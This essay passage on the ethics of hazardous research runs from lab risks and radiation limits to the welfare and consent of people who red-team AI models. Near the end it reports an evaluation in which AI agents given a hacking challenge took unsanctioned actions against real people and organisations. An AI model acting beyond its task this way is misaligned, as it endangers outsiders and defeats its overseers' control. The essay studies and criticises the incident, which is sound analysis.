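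The arguments that depend on killing mostly do not apply to hazardous research. Laboratory staff have not trained to injure anyone, so Margalit and Walzer's argument does not apply to them. The difference between killing and letting die matters to a soldier because the enemy will kill him if he holds his fire. When the organisation chooses between plans A and B, it causes the danger to both groups, so neither choice merely lets people fall ill. The difference could still matter to an individual, such as a technician who could protect herself by venting contaminated air into the street.

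A company's special duties to its staff are a reason to spend more on their safety, but they do not entitle it to make the neighbours less safe. Managers may be tempted by a business version of Kasher and Yadlin's argument, that the company should protect its staff before strangers, but McMahan's example of the mother applies to that version too.

Nearby residents could also benefit from the research, but on McMahan's definition they are expected beneficiaries only if the test lowers their overall risk of harm. Under plan B, each of the 5,000 neighbours faces an extra 1 in a million chance of illness. If the results will cut each neighbour's chance of catching a dangerous disease by 1 in 100,000, that reduction is ten times the added risk, and it may be fair for them to bear some of the risk. If the disease occurs only on another continent, they are bystanders. They would still be bystanders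 if they enjoyed a new restaurant built for laboratory staff, because it would not lower their risk of harm.

If the neighbours are bystanders and the ten employees have freely agreed, the organisation should choose plan A over plan B. Plan B would cause about a third fewer illnesses, but it would impose danger on neighbours who have not agreed to it and will not benefit, with no emergency to excuse this. The case for plan B would be stronger if it prevented nearly all the illnesses, or if the neighbours stood to benefit.

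Finally, if too few employees volunteer for plan A, the organisation might propose plan B, arguing that it cannot ask its staff to take so much risk. Luban rejects a similar excuse from governments whose voters will not tolerate military deaths, because accepting it would let an army kill more foreign civilians the more timid its country's public was. An organisation should not gain a right to endanger its neighbours because its own staff refused the risk. It has to find a safer method or more volunteers, and if it can find neither, it should not run the test.

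## Why research subjects and research staff are protected differently

If the ten employees in the invented case were research subjects, an independent committee would normally have to approve the test before it began. Because they are staff, the organisation that wants the results usually decides whether the danger is justified.

### Two people in the same room

Suppose a hospital infects healthy volunteers with influenza to test a vaccine, and a nurse looks after one of them while he is contagious. In the United States, regulations known as the Common Rule protect the volunteer if a federal agency funds or regulates the study. A review board that includes non-scientists and someone from outside the hospital must approve the study, after checking that the researchers have minimized the risks and will obtain informed consent, normally in writing. The volunteer can leave at any time without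 losing benefits he is otherwise entitled to. Ward, Hurrell and Colligan (2002), in *Ethical Issues in Occupational Health Research*, add that someone who leaves early should generally receive at least a proportionate share of the payment.

A nurse working on a hospital's virus study could catch the same virus as the research subjects, but the ethics board does not have to ask for her consent. She depends on workplace safety law, which requires the hospital to take precautions but protects her right to refuse the work only in limited circumstances. If she walks out halfway through the study, the hospital may be able to discipline her.

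The Common Rule treats research subjects and research staff differently because investigators are studying the subjects and not the staff. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. If a hospital tests the blood of a nurse working on an influenza study to see whether she needs treatment, that is ordinary health care. If investigators later use her identifiable results to learn how influenza spreads among nurses, she becomes a research subject and a board has to review the study. Even then, the board would review how the investigators use her results, not her exposure to the virus, which is a much greater danger to her.

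The difference is partly historical. The American rules on research subjects followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis. Workplace safety law developed mainly in response to industrial accidents and disease. This history explains why there are two systems, but it does not justify giving the nurse less protection.

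### Does dangerous work need a social benefit?

Most medical ethicists have held that if a risky study offers its subjects no medical benefit, it must have a prospect of benefiting society. Payment cannot take the place of that benefit. In the 1990s, for example, chemical companies paid healthy volunteers to swallow pesticide, hoping to get regulators to relax the limits on residues in food.

Alan Wertheimer asked why employers do not have to meet the same requirement. Lobster fishing is dangerous and has little social value beyond satisfying people who like lobster, yet good pay seems to make it acceptable. In 2017, American fishing workers died at a rate of 99.8 per 100,000 full-time workers. If consent and payment can justify a job that dangerous, they should also be able to justify a dangerous experiment.

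Hughes (2020), in *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement*, agrees with Wertheimer that the same standard should apply to research subjects and workers, but concludes that dangerous jobs, like research, need a social benefit. He considers several defenses of treating the two differently and finds none convincing. Research is not always riskier than work, and industrial chemicals can be as hard to understand as experimental drugs. Research subjects may be more passive than workers, but some jobs also consist of following instructions.

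The bioethicists David Wendler and Annette Rid suggest that a dangerous job in a factory making fancy dresses might be acceptable if it were someone's only way to meet basic needs. Research studies, by contrast, are usually too short and infrequent to provide a living. Hughes replies that many people in dangerous jobs could have found safer ones. He accepts that a volunteer's death might damage public trust in research, which could justify stricter regulation. But this does not explain why a fisherman's death should trouble people less.

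Hughes's own argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The same ethical standard applies to paying people to take health risks in research and at work.
2. It is wrong to intend a serious risk to someone as a means to an end, unless there is a special justification, such as preventing a grave evil.
3. If hazard pay is the only good reason to take a risk, people who take it for that reason use their own danger as a means of earning money.
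4. Anyone who invites people to take such a risk intends them to reason in this way.
5. It is therefore wrong to pay people to take serious risks unless they have another good reason to do so, such as a medical benefit to themselves or the social value of the work.

The second premise is a version of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen. Hughes contrasts two radiation studies. In one, a scientist exposes healthy volunteers to radiation to find out how many fall ill, so exposing them to danger is how the study gets its result. In the other, the scientist gives volunteers CT scans to collect images, and the radiation risk is a side effect. The first study would need a much larger benefit to justify it.

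Hughes compares two dangerous jobs, firefighting and mining gemstones for jewellery. A firefighter can do the work to save lives and still demand extra pay for the danger. The miner's only sensible reason to do the work is money, so Hughes thinks it is wrong to offer the job if the danger is serious.

This distinction separates studies that need people to face a danger from other studies, rather than subjects from staff. The test is whether a project would still work if nobody were in danger. The vaccine study would produce the same results if the nurse had a perfect respirator, so the researchers do not intend the risk to her. They also do not intend the risk to the volunteers in the CT study, because the images would be just as good if X-rays were harmless. But if a laboratory sent technicians into a contaminated room to find out whether a new suit leaked, it would be using their exposure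 as evidence and should treat them as research subjects.

The best objection to Hughes's argument is that people who earn hazard pay do not need to be in danger to get what they want. If the gem mine promises a miner an extra $10,000 for the year and new roof supports then make the mine safe, she still gets her money and the company still gets its gems. The company would have preferred a safe mine from the start, because it could have hired people for less. A teenager who dares a friend to drive recklessly, by contrast, wants the friend to be in danger.

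Hughes could reply that she would never have been offered the extra money without the danger, but this shows only that the danger affects the price. A plumber may charge more for a visit at three in the morning because it ruins his sleep, but losing sleep is not how he earns the money. The third and fourth premises therefore look too strong. If it is wrong to endanger miners for jewellery, a simpler explanation is that the danger is out of proportion to the value of jewellery.

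The requirement of a social benefit can be justified without the doctrine of double effect, and it gives no reason to protect staff less than subjects. Practical reasons support some differences in protection. A review board could not approve every shift in every laboratory, and a nurse who leaves without warning may endanger a patient. But an independent committee could review unusually dangerous projects, such as the invented test, and an employer could let staff leave such a project when it is safe to do so, without losing their ordinary jobs.

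### Employees who become research subjects

Employers sometimes study their own staff, for example by testing their blood for a chemical they work with or asking them to try a product the company makes. These employees are then also research subjects, and the American legal scholar Mark Rothstein has argued that researchers should treat them as vulnerable.

In research ethics, people can be vulnerable because they have limited freedom to choose, even if they understand the choice. A healthy microbiologist with a doctorate, for example, may find it hard to refuse an invitation to join a study when it comes from the person who decides her promotion, even if she could refuse a stranger. According to the National Academies' *Ethical Considerations in the Review of Intentional Human Dosing Studies*, American officials have questioned whether institutions unduly influence employees and students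 who join their studies.

Ward and colleagues, who worked at the American government's institute for occupational safety research, set out Rothstein's guidelines for studies of workers. Under these guidelines, someone other than the employer should carry out the study if possible. Supervisors should not recruit participants or see who has joined. Researchers should tell workers that refusing or leaving will not affect their jobs, and whether they will receive treatment or compensation for injuries. Workers and their unions should help plan the study from the beginning.

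Participation is hard to keep secret. Colleagues can see who is wearing an air-sampling pump or going into the examination room, and in a small team a manager may recognise someone from their age and shift. The employer could also match supposedly anonymous data with its personnel records. Ward and colleagues suggest holding some studies off site and outside working hours if people fear retaliation.

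Rothstein also wanted researchers to avoid inducements that might affect a worker's ability to make an informed, voluntary choice. Ward and colleagues go further and write that payment should never be large enough to persuade someone who would not otherwise take part. That rule is too strict, because it would treat any payment that persuades someone to take part as an undue inducement. The National Academies warn against paying so little that a study recruits too many poor people. A better safeguard is to ensure that workers who refuse lose nothing they already have.

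The microbiologist's manager has the same power over her whether he asks her to give blood for a study or to run the hazardous test. Most of Rothstein's guidelines should therefore apply to both requests. However, the organisation cannot always bring in outsiders to run the test, because sometimes only its own staff have the necessary skills.

### Radiation limits

Regulators limit some dangers themselves rather than leaving the amount of risk to employers and staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear activities, sets the annual radiation limits that Shrader-Frechette questioned, which are 5 rem (5,000 millirems) for adult workers and 0.1 rem for the public. A rem measures radiation dose, adjusted for its effect on the body, and a typical chest X-ray gives about 0.01 rem.

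American employers have also had to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, a principle known as ALARA, which applies the necessity requirement to radiation. The dose limit forbids an employer to plan a routine exposure of 6 rem, even if the worker is willing. Under ALARA, the employer also may not plan an exposure of 4 rem, which is within that limit, if inexpensive shielding would cut it to 1 rem.

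In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Commission to reconsider ALARA, and in July 2026 it proposed rules that would keep the annual limits but remove the principle. The final version is planned for 17 February 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026). At first, it was unclear whether the department had changed its policy. The American Institute of Physics reports that the energy secretary removed ALARA by memorandum in January 2026, but Exchange Monitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order* quotes a department spokesperson denying on 16 January that anything had changed.

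The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* proposes replacing ALARA, the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", with precautions that increase as workers' doses approach the limit. For example, employers would have to train people who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem. Under the planned guidance, an employer could reject further protection if it cost more than about $5,200 for each rem it spared one person. For a shield that would spare ten workers 1 rem each, the threshold would be about $52,000. The employer could refuse to buy the shield if it cost $100,000, but would need another reason to refuse if it cost $40,000.

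The Commission argues that employers have pursued tiny reductions in dose at unreasonable cost. Kathryn Higley, president of an American scientific council on radiation protection, told McDermott that a respirator and full protective clothing can cause heat stress more dangerous than the small dose they prevent. But Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that ALARA already allows trade-offs. This is a good reply to the case for abolishing ALARA, though clearer guidance on what counts as "reasonable" would still help employers.

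ALARA also matters because the worker limit is high. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites an estimate that each rem adds about a 1 in 2,000 chance of fatal cancer. At that rate, a year at the 5 rem limit adds about a 1 in 400 chance. When the Commission set the limit in 1991, it aimed for radiation work to be about as safe as work in other industries. That is realistic only if most workers receive far less than 5 rem, and they do, largely because employers have followed ALARA.

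The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which advises regulators worldwide, recommends limiting workers to an average of 2 rem a year. The American regulator earlier declined to adopt this limit, partly because workers were already receiving less. That reason becomes weaker if the regulator gives up ALARA, one of the rules that kept their doses low, so Higley seems right to suggest that the United States may then need to adopt the international limit.

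The proposal would also make it easier to exceed the annual limit. An employer could plan to give a worker up to 10 rem in one year, as long as her total over five years stayed within 25 rem. For example, someone who received 4.5 rem in each of the past four years could receive 7 rem this year. The employer would have to tell the worker the purpose, expected dose and risks beforehand, but the Commission doesn't mention requiring her consent when it describes these conditions.

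A similar procedure has existed since 1991, but the Commission has no record of anyone using it and attributes this to the paperwork. In Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the health physicist Nicole Martinez objected to extending the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. She also feared that employers might reward staff for accepting higher doses, which would make it harder to tell whether their consent was informed and voluntary.

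### Astronauts

NASA limits the radiation an astronaut may receive in space to 600 millisieverts (60 rem) over a career. The limit, adopted in 2022, is the same for men and women of every age. NASA based it on a 3 per cent average risk of death from radiation-induced cancer for a 35-year-old woman, who is especially sensitive to radiation according to its model. Earlier limits varied with age and sex, so women could spend less time in space than men of the same age.

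A trip to Mars would probably exceed the limit. Measurements by the Curiosity rover suggested that a round trip with about 500 days on the surface would expose each astronaut to roughly 1,000 millisieverts.

In 2014, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, considered what NASA should do about missions that could not meet its health standards. The committee rejected loosening the standards for everybody or writing a weaker set for long missions. It thought that NASA could ethically send such a mission only by granting an exception, and recommended three stages of decision:

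1. NASA decides whether any mission that fails to meet the standards could be acceptable, and on what conditions.
2. It decides whether a particular mission meets those conditions.
3. It selects the crew, and each astronaut decides whether to go.

The suggested conditions included great social value, urgency, widely shared benefits, and the lack of a better way to achieve the mission's aims. NASA would also have to minimise the harm, seek independent advice and offer the crew health care for life. In 2017, Congress authorised NASA to monitor and treat former astronauts for conditions associated with spaceflight.

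Astronauts compete for very few places, so they may hide a health problem or private doubts for fear of never flying again. The framework reduces the potential harm by requiring NASA to justify the mission before relying on anyone's willingness to go. The committee also called for a rigorous consent process and careful handling of astronauts' health data. These safeguards do not remove the competition, so NASA could also let astronauts discuss a mission with an independent doctor and decline it without giving their managers a reason.

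The table compares the radiation limits, assuming that each rem adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of fatal cancer. The row on carers refers to another part of the American proposal, which covers people who look after hospital patients during radioactive treatment.

| Person | Limit | Added risk at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | 0.1 rem a year | 1 in 20,000 |
| Patient's carer (proposed) | 2 rem per course of treatment | 1 in 1,000 |
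| Radiation worker | 5 rem a year | 1 in 400 |
| Radiation worker with an extension (proposed) | 10 rem in one year | 1 in 200 |
| Astronaut | 60 rem over a career | 1 in 33 |

The risk estimates are rough because scientists still disagree about the effects of small doses. The Commission considers the usual estimates cautious, but Nuclear News reports that two large studies of radiation workers have so far found that the risk of some cancers rises steadily with total dose, even at low levels.

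### Laboratory infections

Laboratories cannot measure and limit a dose of infection, so they control working conditions through four levels of containment. Level 1 covers microbes that seldom make healthy adults ill. Level 2 adds restricted access and protective cabinets for procedures that might release droplets. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, and requires air to flow into the laboratory from outside. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, staff work in sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply.

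These levels apply even to people who would accept more danger, so a virologist may not choose to handle Ebola on an open bench. Staff have more choice about some measures that mainly protect them. For example, American employers must offer a free hepatitis B vaccine to workers who may come into contact with infected blood, but workers can decline it by signing a form.

Laboratories also use medical surveillance to detect infections that containment failed to prevent. They may store a blood sample from each new employee for comparison, offer vaccines and tell staff to report any fever. Surveillance works well for a disease that appears within days and has a treatment, but it could have done little for Émilie Jaumain, whose prion disease appeared years after her laboratory accident and had no treatment.

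In a review published in *The Lancet Microbe*, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found reports of 309 laboratory-acquired infections worldwide between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. About half were caused by one type of salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning that does not require the highest levels of containment. The true number of infections is certainly larger, since many laboratories never publish their accidents. Nobody knows how many people were at risk either, so the figures cannot show how dangerous laboratory work is or whether it is getting safer.

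### Limits on willing volunteers

An employer is not allowed to let a physicist receive 12 rem as part of her ordinary work, even if she understands radiation, has no money worries and wants to take the dose to finish an experiment she cares about. This looks like paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good.

One reply is that the limit restricts the researcher's employer, not the researcher herself. She remains free to climb mountains or race motorcycles, and nobody has a right to employ her in whatever danger she will tolerate. This is true but incomplete. In practice the limit restricts her as well, because she needs the employer's laboratory to do the experiment.

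One reason to limit the risk an employee may accept, even willingly, is that her willingness affects other people. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in the 1970s that many ice hockey players went without helmets even though they would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one. A player who wore a helmet when others didn't might see slightly less well or look timid. Similarly, if one astronaut offers to accept 1,200 millisieverts of radiation, a rival who wants to stop at 600 may lose a place on the crew. A common limit protects the rival from having to choose between health and career. This justification is strongest where people compete for scarce posts, as they often do in research.

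Employers also cannot reliably distinguish enthusiastic volunteers from frightened ones. If the physicist could waive the limit by signing, so could a technician who feared losing her job. The limit takes an option away from the physicist to protect the technician, which is fair if the physicist loses little. It also gives employers a reason to pay for shielding, since they cannot look for someone willing to work without it.

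These arguments do not answer every complaint. An older astronaut usually has a lower lifetime cancer risk from a given dose than a younger one, so NASA's universal limit may stop a 60-year-old from taking a risk it would allow a 35-year-old to take. If only one person could do a task, and nobody else would feel pressure to follow her example, most of the case for limiting her risk would disappear. A limit would then have to be justified by danger to other people, proportionality or paternalism.

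Exceptions therefore make sense. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission justifies the higher limit for patients' carers on the grounds that they help the patient, receive no payment and knowingly consent. American emergency guidance has allowed rescuers to receive more than 25 rem to save lives, but only if they volunteer and fully understand the risk. In both cases, the person has a strong reason, other than pleasing an employer, to accept the danger.

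The planned extension for radiation workers is harder to defend. A worker's total dose over five years still could not exceed five times the ordinary annual limit, but an employer could use the extension merely to finish maintenance sooner or avoid hiring more people. If regulators adopt it, they should at least require the worker's free agreement and forbid any penalty for refusing.

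## People who test AI systems for danger

Before an AI company releases a new model, testers try to make it do harm. Some pose as criminals or racists to see what it will write for them, and others give it a hacking challenge to see how far it gets. Testing a system by acting as its adversary is usually called red-teaming. A hazardous evaluation is a test that may itself harm the people who run it or people outside. Nobody can yet quantify these dangers as regulators do for radiation, so it matters whether a claim about them rests on measurement, argument or a press report.

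### Who does the work

Employees of AI companies test models that few outsiders have seen. They are usually well paid, partly in company shares. Governments also have testers, the best known at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's model Mythos. Anthropic kept the model from the public in April 2026 because it feared the model's hacking ability. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

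Contractors do similar work for a fixed project or through an outside firm, often without health insurance. Crowdworkers do short paid tasks on websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They usually work alone and may never learn what a task was for.

| Group | Main dangers | What refusing may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees | Disturbing material, overwork, dread about what AI may do | Promotion, the job, shares not yet earned |
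| Government testers | Overwork before releases, dread, blame if a test goes wrong | Promotion, standing in a small field |
| Contractors | Disturbing material with little medical cover | The next contract |
| Crowdworkers | Disturbing material without warning or support | Pay for the task, access to later tasks |

Independent researchers who test a model without the company's permission may also lose their accounts or face legal threats. Legal trouble can extend to arrest, as it did for the programmer Dmitry Sklyarov in 2001.

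### What one experiment measured

The most direct measurements of harm come from Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom employers and blind dates often treat as inferior. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT to express contempt for people like them, and filled in standard psychological questionnaires before and after. The participants made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 successful.

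Participants' distress rose sharply, by an average of 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 86 per cent of people would finish more distressed than they started. Negative feelings rose almost as much. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, though this last result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Their self-esteem and positive feelings did not measurably change.

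Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers. One described a pounding heart, and others felt ashamed or feared that their future would turn out badly. But 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short and wanted to continue, and in interviews participants said that protecting other people from biased AI gave them a sense of power.

The experiment had no comparison group doing some other difficult task, so part of the distress may have come from frustration. Participants who found the task more frustrating showed larger rises in negative feelings. They also answered the second set of questions straight after the task, so the results do not show whether the distress lasted. The choice of participants could have biased the result either way. The researchers turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, who might have reacted worse, but they also looked for people whom the stereotype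 had already hurt. The study does show that a short session can upset people who know that they are talking to a machine and have chosen to provoke it.

### Arguments from other professions

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that months of red-teaming can do lasting damage. They call the work "interactional labor". A red-teamer plays a malicious person, draws a harmful answer out of the model, records it and starts again, whereas a content moderator, who removes harmful posts from a website, mostly looks at what other people have made.

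They expect this to cause more harm because taking part in something terrible can be worse than watching it. American veterans who killed people in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence the veterans had seen. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave pretend electric shocks to a computer-generated learner showed signs of real stress, although they knew nobody was getting hurt.

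Red-teaming is only remotely comparable to killing. It is much closer to the virtual-reality experiment, which suggests a milder effect because people reacted less when they communicated with the learner only by text. Pendse and colleagues did not measure red-teamers themselves, but they cite interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and said they felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work. Those accounts show that some people suffer, but not how many. The red-teamers in a study by Anthropic, however, felt positive about their tasks.

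Content moderators have been studied in larger numbers. In a survey of 188 of them, which Pendse and colleagues also cite, those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed. Red-teamers are unlikely to be immune to the same material, but it is still only a hypothesis that taking on a malicious role adds to the harm.

### Reports of stress at AISI

The Financial Times reported on 22 September 2026 that several AISI staff had taken mental health leave or received professional counselling. Four people with knowledge of the matter blamed the relentless testing before each new release and the speed at which AI was spreading and improving. *Are We Making a Monster?* (Lee Won-ji, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, summarised the story.

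This is weaker evidence than the South Korean experiment because the sources were anonymous, "several" could be a small or large share of the staff, and people in other demanding government jobs also take stress leave. But it points to a different hazard, since neither cause involves reading abusive text. A warning about such text would not have helped, though more testers and longer deadlines might have.

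Dread is harder for an employer to remove, because it may be a reasonable response to what the tester has learned. A prion technician can go home knowing that the prions are locked in the lab, but a tester who believes that an AI system could endanger millions of people still believes it at home. An employer can still tell applicants that the job affects some people this way, and can keep exhaustion from making the dread worse.

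### Information when the work is secret

Testers can give valid consent only if they know what they may see and how it may affect them. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design tasks for crowdworkers, 16 in industry and seven in universities. Nearly all had designed tasks in which workers label harmful material, and nine had designed red-teaming tasks.

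Task designers varied in how they warned crowdworkers. One told workers that a task involved hate speech and explained why it might upset them, while another thought an accurate task description was warning enough. A third thought most crowdworkers had seen so much on the internet that nothing would shock them. Some designers learned only from complaints that their tasks could upset workers, including one complaint from a worker who said the task had given him PTSD. One designer stopped asking for feedback because they expected workers to exaggerate.

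The interviews cannot show how common each practice is. The designers also volunteered to discuss the subject, so they may well be more careful than average.

Several designers worried that warnings would spoil their data. If a researcher wants to know whether people notice bias in a job advertisement, telling them it is biased will change the answer. But a designer can describe the kind of material and its severity without revealing what the study is testing. Poor warnings can also spoil data. One designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly. Kim and colleagues used their recruitment advertisement to warn people about the offensive material, then warned them again in writing before they enrolled and aloud at the start. The participants still broke the chatbots' rules most of the time.

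One university researcher chose not to use Prolific's filter for sensitive tasks because the study needed people the material would affect. Because their reactions were part of the evidence, these workers were research subjects, just like technicians sent into a contaminated room to test a protective suit. Yet every academic interviewed said their ethics board had exempted their work from its stricter rules.

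Another reason companies keep quiet is that a description of a model's weaknesses could help criminals. They commonly ask red-teamers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Such an agreement can reasonably stop a tester from publishing a way around a model's safeguards. But it should not stop her from learning, before she accepts the work, that it involves material about sexual violence and that two of her predecessors left with insomnia, or from telling a doctor or a colleague how the work has affected her. Pendse and colleagues suggest that existing agreements may already leave people free to discuss their feelings, but a contractor who cannot afford a lawyer is unlikely to take the chance, so the company should state that freedom in the contract.

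A company that discloses everything it knows still cannot tell the first person to test a new model what the model will do. She can consent to that uncertainty, as someone studying a new pathogen can, but not if the company has records of earlier testers' injuries that it has not reviewed.

### What a tester has agreed to

Many platforms ask workers only whether they will accept "sensitive" content, a word that can cover anything from swearing to footage of a murder. For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues discussed possible warnings and filters in individual sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three representatives of two platforms. One worker did not mind if a platform broke its promise about explicit content in general, because there was so much of it. A broken promise would have mattered much more if the platform had asked specifically about racist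 content, which had hurt this worker before.

The employer needs to ask for consent separately for reading, writing and role-playing, and for each of the worst subjects. Someone who agrees to sort insults into categories has not agreed to invent them, and agreeing to impersonate a swindler does not cover impersonating a child abuser. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an attack took an average of about seven exchanges with the chatbot and sometimes as many as 26. A tester cannot foresee what will appear later in a conversation, so she needs to be able to stop partway through.

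Employers may be tempted to give the most hurtful material to the people it is about. Kim and colleagues make a good case that targets of a stereotype recognise subtle versions that others miss. That is a reason to invite them to do this testing and to pay them for their expertise, but if a company hired a Black engineer to write software, her expertise does not make it part of her job to spend a month extracting racist abuse from a chatbot.

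### Shares and piecework

Suppose a company tells a software engineer that it will dismiss her unless she spends a month red-teaming a model for violent content. She earns $300,000 a year, and in two months she will receive shares worth $200,000. A crowdworker earns $1,500 a month, including $600 from tasks with violent content, and needs $1,400 for rent and food. If she declines all of those tasks and finds no other work, she will have $900 a month.

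The engineer could lose far more money by refusing, but the crowdworker is less free to refuse. Like the microbiologist with three other job offers, the engineer could live well enough without this job. Her consent is therefore void only on Dougherty's stricter view, and only if she gave it because of the threat. No client owes the crowdworker a particular task, so nobody is threatening her. But on Olsaretti's account, her choice is not voluntary if she accepts the task only to pay her rent.

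The engineer's company should therefore withdraw its threat. The crowdworker's clients have her permission, but they owe her fair pay, and help if the work makes her ill. They could also make it easier for her to refuse by offering other tasks.

Some clients threaten to withhold pay from crowdworkers who stop early. One designer interviewed for *Locating Risk* told workers that they could leave at any time without harm, although anyone who left early would not be paid. A worker who finds the material unbearable after 40 minutes of a 45-minute task has already earned most of the money, so withholding it penalises her for stopping. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who stopped, and one participant finished ten minutes early.

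A similar distinction applies to shares, which normally "vest", or become the employee's own, after a set period of work. A company that cancels vested shares is taking back pay that the employee has already earned. Until Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing staff with the loss of vested equity unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the threat and said that it had never carried it out. Unvested shares are payment for work not yet done, so an employee who resigns has no claim to them. But an employee dismissed for refusing a test outside her job can fairly complain that the company stopped her from earning them.

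### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train AI models, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards systems too powerful for people to control.

He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff had to stay for six before any shares vested. He therefore gave up the prospect of Anthropic equity rather than equity he already owned, although the headline of Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, says that he "gave up his equity". He still owns equity in OpenAI. Mills does not say how much the Anthropic shares would have been worth, but they could have been valuable, since the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion,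 according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Coxon's case shows that the money an employee loses by resigning can depend on when she leaves, although nobody had asked him to run a dangerous test or punished him. He knew the vesting rule and could have waited two more months. An evaluator in her fourth month would also lose her first shares if her manager assigned her a test she could not face and resigning were her only way to refuse. A colleague who joined three months earlier could resign over the same test and keep her first shares, regardless of which of them objected more strongly.

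Equity may also affect what staff say about danger. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". People who still hold shares have a financial reason to keep quiet, especially before a sale. Even so, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly supported some of Coxon's claims while still working there. In July, more than 1,300 staff of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow the automation of AI research. Speaking up alongside many colleagues, or from a senior post, is presumably safer than refusing privately as a new evaluator.

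### Whether testers need the exposure

A test may need disturbing material without everyone on the team having to see it. A company can use software to generate and sort the crudest examples, and ask people to review only the cases that need human judgement. Kim and colleagues accept that automated red-teaming is cheaper and easier to scale, but they argue that people are better at finding prejudice that depends on context. If so, the test can justify some human exposure to subtle insults, but much less exposure to repeated obvious ones. The software will improve, so a company cannot rely on a division of work it chose two years ago.

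Screening is another way to reduce harm. The seven applicants whom Kim and colleagues turned away had reported symptoms such as disturbed sleep or being constantly on guard. An employer that gave its staff the same questionnaire would learn health information that it could later use against them. An outside clinician could do the screening instead and tell the company only who is available for the work. People who fail the screening should get other work rather than lose income.

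The benefit also has to be large enough, which depends on what happens to the results, and testers often never hear about that. If a company will release the model on Friday whatever testers find, their distress does very little good. Kim and colleagues' participants had a reason most testers lack for accepting the risk, since people like them would benefit from less prejudiced chatbots. They received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour.

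### The people outside the test

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI had been giving a hacking challenge to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert.

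Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate is not an estimate of how it would behave in ordinary use, because AISI had turned off some of the companies' safeguards, the instructions in some runs wrongly made the challenge look impossible, and many of the actions were connected.

Informed, written consent from all the AISI staff who ran the challenge would have made no difference to the people the agents targeted. Anthropic and OpenAI had let AISI switch off safeguards, but they could not consent for those people either. Some of the people targeted even helped prevent harm. AISI acknowledges that success and failure were close in several cases, and that human vigilance made the difference.

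The test also seems to have failed the necessity requirement. AISI gave the agents open access to the internet so that they could download tools, although it already used tighter controls in its other evaluations. It had no system for monitoring this one live. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and could now resume most of its work. The safer method therefore meant a delay of about nine weeks.

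Nine weeks without these tests is a real loss if companies keep releasing models in the meantime. AISI can also argue that the public is better off because it discovered this behaviour in a test, before more capable agents came into wide use. Both points support testing agents, but neither shows that the agents needed access to strangers. Testing them in a closed copy of part of the internet might have revealed much the same behaviour. If a future test does need the open internet, its designers should weigh the full danger to outsiders, however willing the staff are, and someone with no stake in the results should check their reasoning.

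A tester who sees a danger to outsiders has stronger grounds for refusing than one who fears only for her own health, because she cannot accept that risk on their behalf.

### Reporting a danger and refusing a task

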